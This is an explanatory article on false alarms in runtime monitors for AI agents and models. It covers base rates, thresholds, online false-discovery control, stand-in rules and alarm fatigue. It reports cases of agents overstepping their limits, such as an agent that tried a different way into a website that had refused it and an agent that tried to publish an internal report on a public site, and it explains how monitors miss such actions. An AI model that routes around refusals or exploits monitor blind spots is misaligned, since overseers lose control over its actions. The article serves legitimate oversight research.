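# False alarms in the runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems, and how to reduce them

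## What does a runtime monitor do, and what counts as a false alarm?

A runtime monitor is a program or model that checks an AI system while it operates and can raise an alarm when the system's behaviour looks unsafe or abnormal. The idea is older than language models. Engineers call it runtime verification and use it in aircraft, spacecraft and semi-autonomous vehicles, which can enter more states than anyone could test beforehand. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue that neural networks need the same protection, because they often fail on data unlike their training data and developers tend to discover this only after release. The need is even clearer for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software, and can do damage before anyone has read what they did.

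A runtime monitor works on a live system, ideally fast enough that an alarm can still change what happens next. "Monitoring" often has a wider meaning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word for any measurement of a system in operation, including field studies and incident tracking.

### From observation to response

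Every runtime monitor follows roughly the same steps. Software records what the AI system is doing, and the monitor converts that record into a score. A higher score means that a token (a word or piece of a word), an action or a whole agent run (everything the agent does on one task) looks more suspicious. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or another program responds.

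Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run automatically, but a shell command first goes to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If its first output is to block the command, a slower second check follows. Here the classifier would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, so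 that it can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in the user.

A monitor that answers only yes or no still has an implicit score and threshold. Anthropic instructs the first pass to "err on the side of blocking", which amounts to setting a low threshold.

Besides blocking, an operator can pause the agent, revoke its access to a tool or pass the decision to a human reviewer. But participants in the workshops behind the NIST report complained that it was unclear how to respond when a monitor found an anomaly.

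### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. *Tether* (2026) describes one for coding agents that enforces a written policy on system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. Engineers can predict exactly how such a monitor will behave, but it catches only what its rules describe. In a preliminary study of coding agents, *Cadence* (2026) found that rule-based monitors miss reasoning errors that follow no fixed pattern.

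An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model produces those numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation and can give a score at every token.

Other monitors, such as auto mode's classifier, are language models that review transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has described another that reads each proposed action before the agent executes it and pauses the run for human review if the action looks harmful. These monitors can take account of what the user asked for, which a fixed rule mostly cannot, but they can also misinterpret the request.

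Detectors of unusual behaviour learn from recorded runs. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) maps the states an agent passes through and raises an alarm when the agent loops too much or visits too few distinct states. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a system moves from each state to each other state, uses those counts to estimate the probability that a run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls too low.

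Some monitors check the input data for changes and do not examine the model's behaviour. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend them because nobody has the correct answers when a deployed model makes its predictions. Models that find polyps in medical images, for example, detect fewer of them when the lighting or the hospital changes. A detector can show that the images have changed but not whether any single diagnosis is wrong, so its alarm is evidence only of a risk of error.

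### False, nuisance and duplicate alarms

*AC 25.1322-1* (2010), guidance on cockpit alerts from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. An alert is false if a failure of the alerting system or its sensor caused it. A nuisance alert comes from a system working as designed but is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances.

The definition of a false alert is too narrow for AI monitors, because a classifier can misjudge a harmless command even when nothing is broken. From here on, a false alarm is an alarm raised when the event the monitor is meant to detect did not occur, whatever the cause. A nuisance alarm is correct by the monitor's rule but needs no response. A miss is a real event that raises no alarm.

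False alarms and nuisance alarms need different fixes. Suppose a policy forbids an agent to read a certain file, and the agent runs grep, a tool that searches the text of many files at once, over the folder that contains it. The agent has then read the file without intending to. *Tether* treats such reads as a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls. Evaluators will usually count the alarm as a false positive, but the monitor detected the read correctly, and a more accurate sensor would raise the same alarm. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) concerns a similar case, in which a value changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. A guard that blocks every action based on outdated information will block some actions that the change did not affect.

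A duplicate alarm reports an event that another alarm has already reported. When an aircraft engine shuts down, the generator, hydraulic pump and bleed-air system each produce alerts, and the FAA describes an "umbrella message" that replaces them with a single notice of the shutdown. An agent that issues the same forbidden command five times can likewise produce five alarms about one event. None of the five is false, but counting alarms gives a different total from counting events.

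Misses can also happen at several points. The Indian Express reports that METR found a harmful action could fall outside its monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer. In the last case, the monitor flagged the action, but the system as a whole still missed it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company asks an agent to attack the company's test server. The agent searches for passwords and probes for weak points, using the same commands a thief would, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor is meant to detect any search through stored credentials, the event occurred, so the alarm is a nuisance but not false. The alarm is false if the monitor is meant to detect only *unauthorised* searches, because the company authorised this one. The team can use either definition, but it has to choose one before it starts counting false alarms.

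The second definition also requires the monitor to have information about permission. Auto mode's designers withhold the agent's own prose from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Information about permission therefore has to come from the user or the configuration. Sometimes the monitor also needs information about the agent's surroundings. A later version checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the same transfer can be routine or a leak, depending on the destination.

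An agent that tries again after a refusal is harder to judge. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its agents, while compiling public data on medical spending, was refused by the Australian Medicare website and then tried another way in. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the monitoring system should have treated this sequence as a red flag. But auto mode depends on agents trying again, and its refusal message includes an instruction to find a safer path, so an alarm on every retry would also flag behaviour the designers asked for. A retry warrants an alarm if the agent is still pursuing what the system just refused, which a monitor cannot determine if it records only that the agent was refused and then retried. For example, an alarm is warranted when an agent fails a pre-deployment check and reruns the command with a flag that skips the check, but not when it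 loses access to one folder and saves its report to another that it is permitted to use.

The last case is an alarm that prevents harm. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, so nothing leaked. If an alarm is true only when a leak occurs, this alarm was false, as is every alarm that prevents a leak. It makes more sense to count an alarm as true when the agent attempts an action that would cause a leak.

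That works less well for monitors that predict violations. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If an alarm sounds at minute eight and the robot goes back, it may have been about to go back anyway. The intervention makes this impossible to check in deployment, whereas researchers running a test can ignore the alarm and let the run continue. In driving scenarios, Wang and colleagues report warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that produced no false alarms.

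### Rates, and the units they need

Researchers describe a monitor's accuracy with proportions such as recall, the share of real events that raise an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that are real. *Automata from Agent Traces* shows how changing a monitor's alarm threshold affects both. On runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent, a monitor with a strict threshold had 100% precision but caught only 11.3% of failures. With a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures at 86.4% precision.

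Those high precision figures have to be judged against the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. The paper reports a "lift" of 1.02 for its main rule on the same agent. Lift ordinarily means precision divided by base rate. If the paper uses the term that way, most of the runs failed anyway, and an alarm on every run would have been almost as precise. Unsafe actions in deployment are far rarer than failed coding tasks, and a later section works out how rarity affects precision.

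Detection delay is the time from the start of a real event to the alarm. The *Automata* monitor raises no alarms during a warm-up period equal to a tenth of the average run, so if an agent goes wrong at its first step, the delay is at least that long. This wastes some computing time if the agent is looping, but it would be far too long if the agent were deleting something.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, so it depends on what counts as a case. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a rate of 29.3% for formal monitors, which check recorded runs against precise rules. The two monitors could be equally good even though the second rate is about seventy times higher, because the first is per call and the second is per run. If each call carried an independent 0.4%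 chance of a false alarm, a harmless run of 87 calls would raise at least one about 29% of the time, and a run of 500 calls about 86% of the time. These figures only illustrate the effect of run length, because real false alarms cluster when an agent working on an odd but legitimate task trips the same rule repeatedly.

The same false alarm rate can also look different in other units. At 0.4% per call, a company whose agents make 100,000 harmless calls a day would get about 400 false alarms daily. The rate can also be expressed as the mean time between false alarms, which is how long a monitor runs on harmless data, on average, before it raises an alarm. Here that is 250 calls. A probe that scores every token needs a far lower rate per token to be tolerable, since a single run may contain many thousands of tokens.

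Some published figures include justified alarms as well as false ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found refusals in roughly 10% of its sessions. This figure includes both justified and mistaken refusals.

### Who decides that an alarm was false?

To calculate any of these rates, someone has to know the correct label for each case, and often nobody does. Rao and colleagues list missing reference data among the barriers to monitoring, and cite research finding that correct labels after deployment are often late, costly or unavailable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people judge the flagged cases to estimate false alarms and review a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate misses. Many teams will find the first task easier to keep up, because the monitor has already picked out the flagged cases, while people have to search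 for the misses.

Auto mode's published error rates depend heavily on how the examples were labeled. The 0.4% false-alarm rate corresponds to about 40 blocked calls, and Anthropic does not explain in its post how those calls were determined to be harmless. To measure misses, the company collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine. These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

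A team also cannot rely on users to decide whether an alarm is false. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts, and only 143 refused it. Anthropic was testing its own product against human review and had an interest in the comparison, but the low refusal rate is concerning even without it. A team that counted an alarm as false whenever the user would have clicked "approve" would mislabel many real alarms.

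Checking can't settle some disputes, because the rule itself is unclear. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora said, and he expects many organisations to check their agents against an unwritten sense of good behaviour. For example, auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a user who asked it to clean up old branches, and did want the shared ones deleted, gets a false alarm. A more generous reading of the request produces misses instead. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then accepted a loose remark as consent. When a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for instance, the classifier took this to cover a force-push, a command that overwrites the existing history.

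Clear instructions help only if the monitor receives and applies them. When Anthropic's engineers tried a classifier that received the tool calls but not the user's messages, it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. *Tether* ran auto mode on its own test runs and found that auto mode's false positives came mainly from file edits that the task description had explicitly allowed.

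## Why do accurate monitors still produce mostly false alarms?

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are unsafe. A monitor checks each run once, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 9 of the 10 unsafe runs, but it also raises an alarm on about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless runs. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9 are real. The monitor classifies 99.9% of all runs correctly, but its precision is only 0.9%.

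Accurate monitors still produce mostly false alarms because the base rate of unsafe runs is low. Harmless runs outnumber unsafe ones by about 100,000 to 1, so a monitor that wrongly flags even a tiny share of the harmless runs raises more false alarms than there are unsafe runs.

### How the base rate limits precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a monitor's precision from three numbers. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. A share b × r of all runs are unsafe and raise an alarm, while a share (1 − b) × f are harmless and raise an alarm. Precision is therefore:

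precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Half the alarms are real when the false alarm rate, f, equals (b × r) / (1 − b). In the example, that is 0.0009%, or 9 false alarms per million harmless runs. The monitor's actual rate of 0.1% is about 110 times as high.

| False-positive rate per run | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
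| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Better recall barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 10 unsafe runs at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%.

The same calculation in odds shows how strong the evidence from an alarm has to be. An unsafe run is 900 times as likely as a harmless one to raise an alarm (90% divided by 0.1%). This number is the likelihood ratio. Before the alarm, the odds that a run is unsafe are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies them by 900, to about 1 to 111, but they started so low that the run is still probably harmless. For an alarm to mean even odds that a run is unsafe, the monitor would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000.

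Anthropic's published figures for auto mode are a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, so the monitor is roughly 200 times as likely to flag a call that oversteps the user's instructions as one that doesn't. Half its alarms would be real only if about 1 call in 200 overstepped. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the two rates on different samples.

Precision on a test set can therefore be very misleading. If half the runs in a test set are unsafe, the monitor in the example has a precision of 99.9%. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over to deployment if the test cases resemble real ones, but precision has to be recalculated for the real base rate. Precision can also change suddenly. If an attacker hijacked 1,000 of the company's million runs, the same monitor would raise 900 real alarms in addition to its usual 1,000 false ones, and its precision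 would rise to 47%.

The absence of an alarm is less informative than it looks, because nearly every run is safe to begin with. In the example, about 99.9999% of the runs without an alarm are safe, but the figure would still be 99.999% if the monitor never raised an alarm.

Showing that a monitor has a low enough false-positive rate also takes many test runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0009%, a team would need about 330,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms. Ten thousand such runs would only show that the rate is below about 0.03%.

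### The problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers had this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The fallacy is people's tendency to ignore the base rate, or how common a condition is, when they interpret a test. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

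Axelsson then imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 records in 100,000. Even with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real. With 70% recall, 58% would be real. With perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% would be real.

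Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Systems that learned normal behaviour and flagged anything unusual had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that looked for known attacks came close to the required rate, but he doubted that the tests represented real use. In the largest evaluation, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. False-alarm rates did not rise similarly, and he suspected this was because the harmless traffic hardly differed between training and testing.

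Axelsson's arithmetic was not in dispute, but he left several of its inputs open. He assumed the base rate rather than measuring it. He also did not know how many records a detector should examine before it counted as having missed an attack, or how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate.

Later work has answered these questions only in part. *Understanding Intrusion Detection Through Visualization* (Axelsson and Sands, 2006) follows a chapter on the base-rate problem with several on visual displays, including ways to make a self-learning detector easier to use. These displays help people deal with false alarms but do not make harmless activity less common. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) still found relatively high numbers of false positives in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, and argued that researchers should analyse false positives as closely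 as true positives. The base rate remains hard to measure because a team cannot count unsafe cases that nobody noticed.

### Repeated checks on one run

The monitor in the opening example checked each run once, but a monitor that checks every action or token has many chances to raise a false alarm during a long harmless run.

Suppose each check on a harmless run has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent. The chance that one check stays silent is 1 − p, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is therefore:

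1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate per step has a 4.9% chance of raising a false alarm during a 50-step run. If the monitor in the example checked 50 steps per run at that rate and still caught 9 of the 10 unsafe runs, it would flag about 49,000 harmless runs a day, and its precision would be about 0.02%. Long inputs are a particular problem for probes. A probe with a false-positive rate of one in a million per token has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 tokens but a 9.5% chance over 100,000.

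When the false alarm rate per check, p, is small, the chance of a false alarm in a run of n checks is close to n × p, so a team can divide the rate it wants per run by n to find the p it needs. Reaching 0.0009% per run would require about one false alarm in 5.6 million steps for runs of 50 steps, or about one in 11 billion tokens for runs of 100,000 tokens.

If each check in a 50-step run has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and false alarms are independent, the run has a 4.9% chance of at least one. Independence means that a false alarm at one step doesn't change the chance of one at another. Real monitors seldom meet this condition because their false alarms tend to cluster. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same runs cause a false alarm at every step, to 5%, if no run ever has more than one. The 4.9% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

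False alarms average 0.05 per run whether or not they are independent. Suppose they all fall in one run in 200, with ten in each of those runs. Then only 0.5% of harmless runs raise a false alarm, and a reviewer can dismiss each group of ten together. A team that assumes independence will therefore overestimate how many runs it has to review.

*Tether* found that auto mode could reach different verdicts on the same recorded run, because language models produce their outputs partly at random. Each time an agent resubmits a harmless action, there is therefore another chance of a false alarm.

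### Many monitors at once

The formula also applies when several monitors watch the same run. Twenty independent monitors, each with a false-positive rate of 1% per run, would together raise a false alarm on 18% of harmless runs. If each of the twenty monitors checks 50 steps, there are 1,000 checks per run, and even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per check would raise an alarm on 9.5% of harmless runs.

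Detectors of data drift, which compare incoming data with older reference data, face both problems because they run every day and often test many features (columns of data) at once. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often five such detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh drew one random batch a day, for 30 simulated days, from a standard table of personal and income data with about 30,000 rows and 14 features. Because every batch came from the same table, every alarm was false. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 rows and repeated each setting five times.

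Batch size had the largest effect, and it most affected the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and measures how much the share in each bin has changed. With 50 rows a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average number of days with an alarm fell to 29 at 100 rows, 12.2 at 150 and 1.6 at 200. With 300 or more rows, PSI raised no alarms.

Chance variation in small batches explains much of this. With ten bins and no real change, the index still averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size. For 50 rows that is 0.18 per feature, close to the usual industry threshold of 0.2. Singh used that threshold for every batch size, although the noise shrinks as batches grow. Statistical tests avoid this particular problem because they account for sample size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, averaged no more than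 0.4 false-alarm days at any batch size.

Singh also shifted the age column by 5 to 20 years, phasing in the change over ten days, to see what the detectors would miss. For the 20-year shift, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days and PSI on 84%. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), raised almost as few false alarms as the KS test on unchanged data, but it never detected the drift at any size, so its low false-positive rate did not make it a useful monitor.

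*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* is a small study of one dataset, with artificial drift in one column, and its evidence on multiple testing is weak. A common way to limit false alarms from running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The paper's abstract reports that the correction reduces false alarms but often causes detectors to miss real drift. However, its tables list identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction, and they give detection rates only without it. The paper also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as about 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036.

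A test with a 5% error rate should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but without correction, the three statistical tests averaged 0.6 or fewer. The tests may have been stricter than the paper describes, which would have left few false alarms for the correction to remove.

The Bonferroni correction makes each monitor miss more real events, although the study does not demonstrate this. Suppose a monitor's score follows a bell curve on harmless data, and a real event raises the average score by 2.5 standard deviations. With a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor catches about 80% of events. If a team runs 14 such monitors and applies the correction, each one catches only about 42%.

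### What the statistical corrections guarantee

These corrections work with p-values. A p-value is the probability that harmless data would produce a score at least as high as the one observed, so a small p-value is evidence that something is wrong.

To limit the chance of any false alarm among m tests to 5%, a monitor using the Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only for p-values below 5%/m. This limit holds however the tests depend on each other, but it covers only the tests counted in m. If a team corrects for the 14 features it tests each day but not for the number of days, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month can still be as high as 79%, assuming the days are independent.

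A monitor that runs indefinitely has no final number of tests, m, by which to divide the permitted error. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) describes halving the permitted error at each test instead, so that the total never exceeds the limit. But a 5% limit leaves only about one in 20 million for the twentieth test, so the monitor will miss almost everything by then.

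An alternative is to tolerate some false alarms and limit the share of alarms that are false. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate, which is closely related to precision. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank.

For example, a team might run ten monitors and accept a false discovery rate of 10%. Three monitors have p-values of 0.001, 0.012 and 0.025, and the other seven have p-values above 0.2. Bonferroni with the same 10% allowance would set a limit of 0.01 for every monitor and raise one alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, so it raises three. If the tests are independent, on average at most 10% of the alarms it raises will be false.

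The procedure needs all the p-values before it can rank them, so a monitor that must decide immediately whether to block a command can't use it. Javanmard and Montanari's 2015 paper gives two rules for a continuous stream. LOND loosens the limit as the number of past alarms grows. LORD works through a list of shrinking limits and returns to the top after each alarm. Both build on an earlier idea called alpha investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each alarm restores some of it.

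Their later paper, *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), proves that a broad family of such rules keeps the false discovery rate below the chosen level, provided the p-values of harmless cases are independent of all the others. Successive steps in an agent run clearly violate this assumption. The 2015 paper gives a version of LOND for tests with any dependence, and the 2016 paper gives a general upper bound for dependent tests.

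The guarantee also applies to the average share of alarms that are false. When a monitor raises few alarms, the actual share in a given period can be much higher, so Javanmard and Montanari developed further rules that limit the chance of this.

Later papers adapt these methods to more situations. *ADDIS* (2019) handles tests whose p-values on harmless data tend to be too high. *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (2021) covers decisions that can wait until a deadline, which would suit a monitor whose alarms go into a daily review but not one that blocks commands. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) extends the ranking method to streams.

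The base rate still limits all of these methods. In the opening example, there are about 100,000 harmless runs between one unsafe run and the next. LORD's shrinking limits must add up to no more than the chosen false discovery rate, so after 100,000 tests without an alarm, the limit can be at most that rate divided by 100,000. For a rate of 50%, that is 0.0005%, close to the 0.0009% calculated earlier with Bayes' rule. LORD applies this strict threshold automatically, but if the monitor's scores don't separate harmful runs from harmless ones well enough, it will miss the harmful ones. On a day with no unsafe runs, every alarm is false, so limiting the false discovery rate to 10% means allowing at most a 10% chance of any alarm that day.

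All of this depends on accurate p-values. Estimating a p-value of 0.0005% directly from recorded examples requires at least 200,000 harmless runs, and the estimate becomes outdated if normal behaviour changes.

### Rules that match a stand-in for harm

Besides the false alarms that occur by chance, many occur because a monitor detects something that often accompanies harm instead of the harm itself. For example, a monitor meant to catch theft may flag payments. Such a monitor makes the same mistake every time an agent repeats the same harmless action, and if its rule outputs only yes or no, operators have no threshold they can raise to reduce these false alarms.

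Drift is only a stand-in for error, so *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* instead tests whether a model's error has risen. Because the test doesn't have the correct answers, it must estimate the error and allow for uncertainty in the estimate.

The 29.3% false-positive rate for formal monitors, which *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites, also comes from stand-ins. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks logical rules about the order of events. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. Many of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. On runs with the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful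 attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%.

The rules failed to separate successful attacks from harmless runs because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user sends only one message per run, which states the task at the start, so a rule against unapproved payments applied to every payment. In banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel tasks, which involve few payments, it flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

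The 29.3% is not a typical error rate for formal monitoring. Kekatos and colleagues point out that simple keyword matching would have produced the same verdicts. In τ-bench, a benchmark that instructs agents to ask for confirmation, they found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of runs. The same rules might work much better there, but the researchers could not measure detection because τ-bench does not label attacks.

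The likelihood ratio on AgentDojo is only 2.4. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules unsuitable for blocking actions and better suited to selecting runs for human review. Even human review would be impractical at the scale of the opening example, because the monitor would select about 293,000 harmless runs a day.

A more specific rule raises fewer false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the recipient is a supplier in the transaction history, while in the attack, the recipient's account number appears only in an email. They therefore changed the payment rule to flag only recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data. This lowered the rule's false-positive rate on banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks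 from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Those false-positive rates come from only 25 harmless runs. In a larger pool of 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because the new rule flags only payments that the old rule also flagged. The improvement is reliable but modest, since the likelihood ratio rose only from 1.8 to 2.9.

Better information can also reduce false alarms from a language-model monitor. When *Tether* gave auto mode the written policy for its test tasks, the false-positive rate fell to 3.5%. But auto mode also missed more attacks, because it sometimes allowed requests to internet addresses that the policy did not permit.

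*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* better isolates the effect of using a stand-in. Suppose an agent reads a record saying that a saved copy of some data has passed validation, and prepares to publish the copy. Before the agent publishes it, another program changes the record, either by adding a routine audit entry or by noting that validation has since failed. Both changes give the record a new version number, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe.

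The researchers built sixteen operations of this kind on a real database and compared three guards. The first blocked the action if anything in the database had changed, the second if the version of the record the agent had read had changed, and the third only if the conditions for a safe action no longer held. All three prevented every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. But across 1,600 harmless changes, the first guard blocked the agent every time, the second 80% of the time, and the third never. These blocks are nuisance alarms if the guards are meant to detect version changes, but false alarms if they are meant to detect harm.

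The 80% reflects the test's design. In 1,280 of the 1,600 cases, the harmless change affected the record itself, and the version guard blocked all of them. In practice, its false-alarm rate depends on how often harmless changes occur. In a separate experiment with sixteen other programs writing to the database, the version guard's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

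Checking the exact conditions works only if someone lists them all. The researchers tried five further dangers that the conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The guard that checked conditions allowed all five. The version guard blocked the three that happened to alter the record and missed the two that changed data stored elsewhere.

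## What do false alarms cost, and where should the threshold sit?

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and after enough of them the reviewer may respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them. If software acts on alarms automatically, a false one blocks a user or stops legitimate work. Missing a real problem can do far more harm than a false alarm, so a team that sets its threshold only to avoid false alarms will usually set it too high.

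### Alarms in intensive care

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many false or irrelevant alarms. It drew public attention in the United States in 2010, when a hospital patient's heart stopped after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

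Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm disturbances, using all the recorded heart traces and, where necessary, blood pressure and other signals. They found that 88.8% were false, ranging from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly rhythm, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow one. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

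One patient produced 45% of the judged alarms, because the monitor failed to detect heartbeats that looked small on most of its leads. This doesn't explain the overall result, since even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* summarises an earlier one-week count in a children's unit, in which 68% of 2,176 alarms were false and only about 5% led to a change in treatment.

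Many of the true alarms in San Francisco were nuisance alarms. Drew and colleagues set aside one patient whose implanted device ended each episode of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. That left 168 true alarms for the condition. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The researchers suggested delaying some alarms (see the next section). The hospital also silenced its alarm for a different rhythm, one that guidelines say not to treat, and expected this to remove more than 4,000 alarm sounds a month.

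Drew and colleagues measured the burden of alarms by counting them, but they did not measure how nurses responded, so their figures don't show how many false alarms it takes before people stop paying attention.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss and colleagues, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding manual task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' precision, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

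Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are real. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them ignores a quarter of the real events and makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who responds to every alarm.

The effect would be severe at the precision typical of rare-event monitors. At the company in the previous section, 9 of the 1,009 daily alarms are real. If reviewers there matched their response rate to that precision without first examining the alarms, they would respond to a real one about once every twelve days. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment, in which precision never fell below 25%.

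Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the matching. Schuler's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), reviews four experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When they could not check an alarm, most either followed at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. They ignored that many only when precision was 50% or lower. Schuler points out that this classification covers the whole session, so it would count someone who switched from following every alarm to ignoring every alarm as having a mixed strategy.

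Manzey and colleagues also found that participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against further information, even when checking took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again when their other work became more demanding. This is more encouraging for AI monitors than the 1995 result, because a reviewer can usually open the transcript of a run. But a reviewer with a long queue is much like the overloaded participants.

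In Schuler's own analysis, which pools data from many studies of people doing two tasks at once, participants checked alarms less as precision rose and more often followed them without checking.

False alarms may also make people respond more slowly to warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested how a warning's precision affects response time, and later researchers cite the experiment as evidence of this effect.

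### When does an unreliable aid stop helping?

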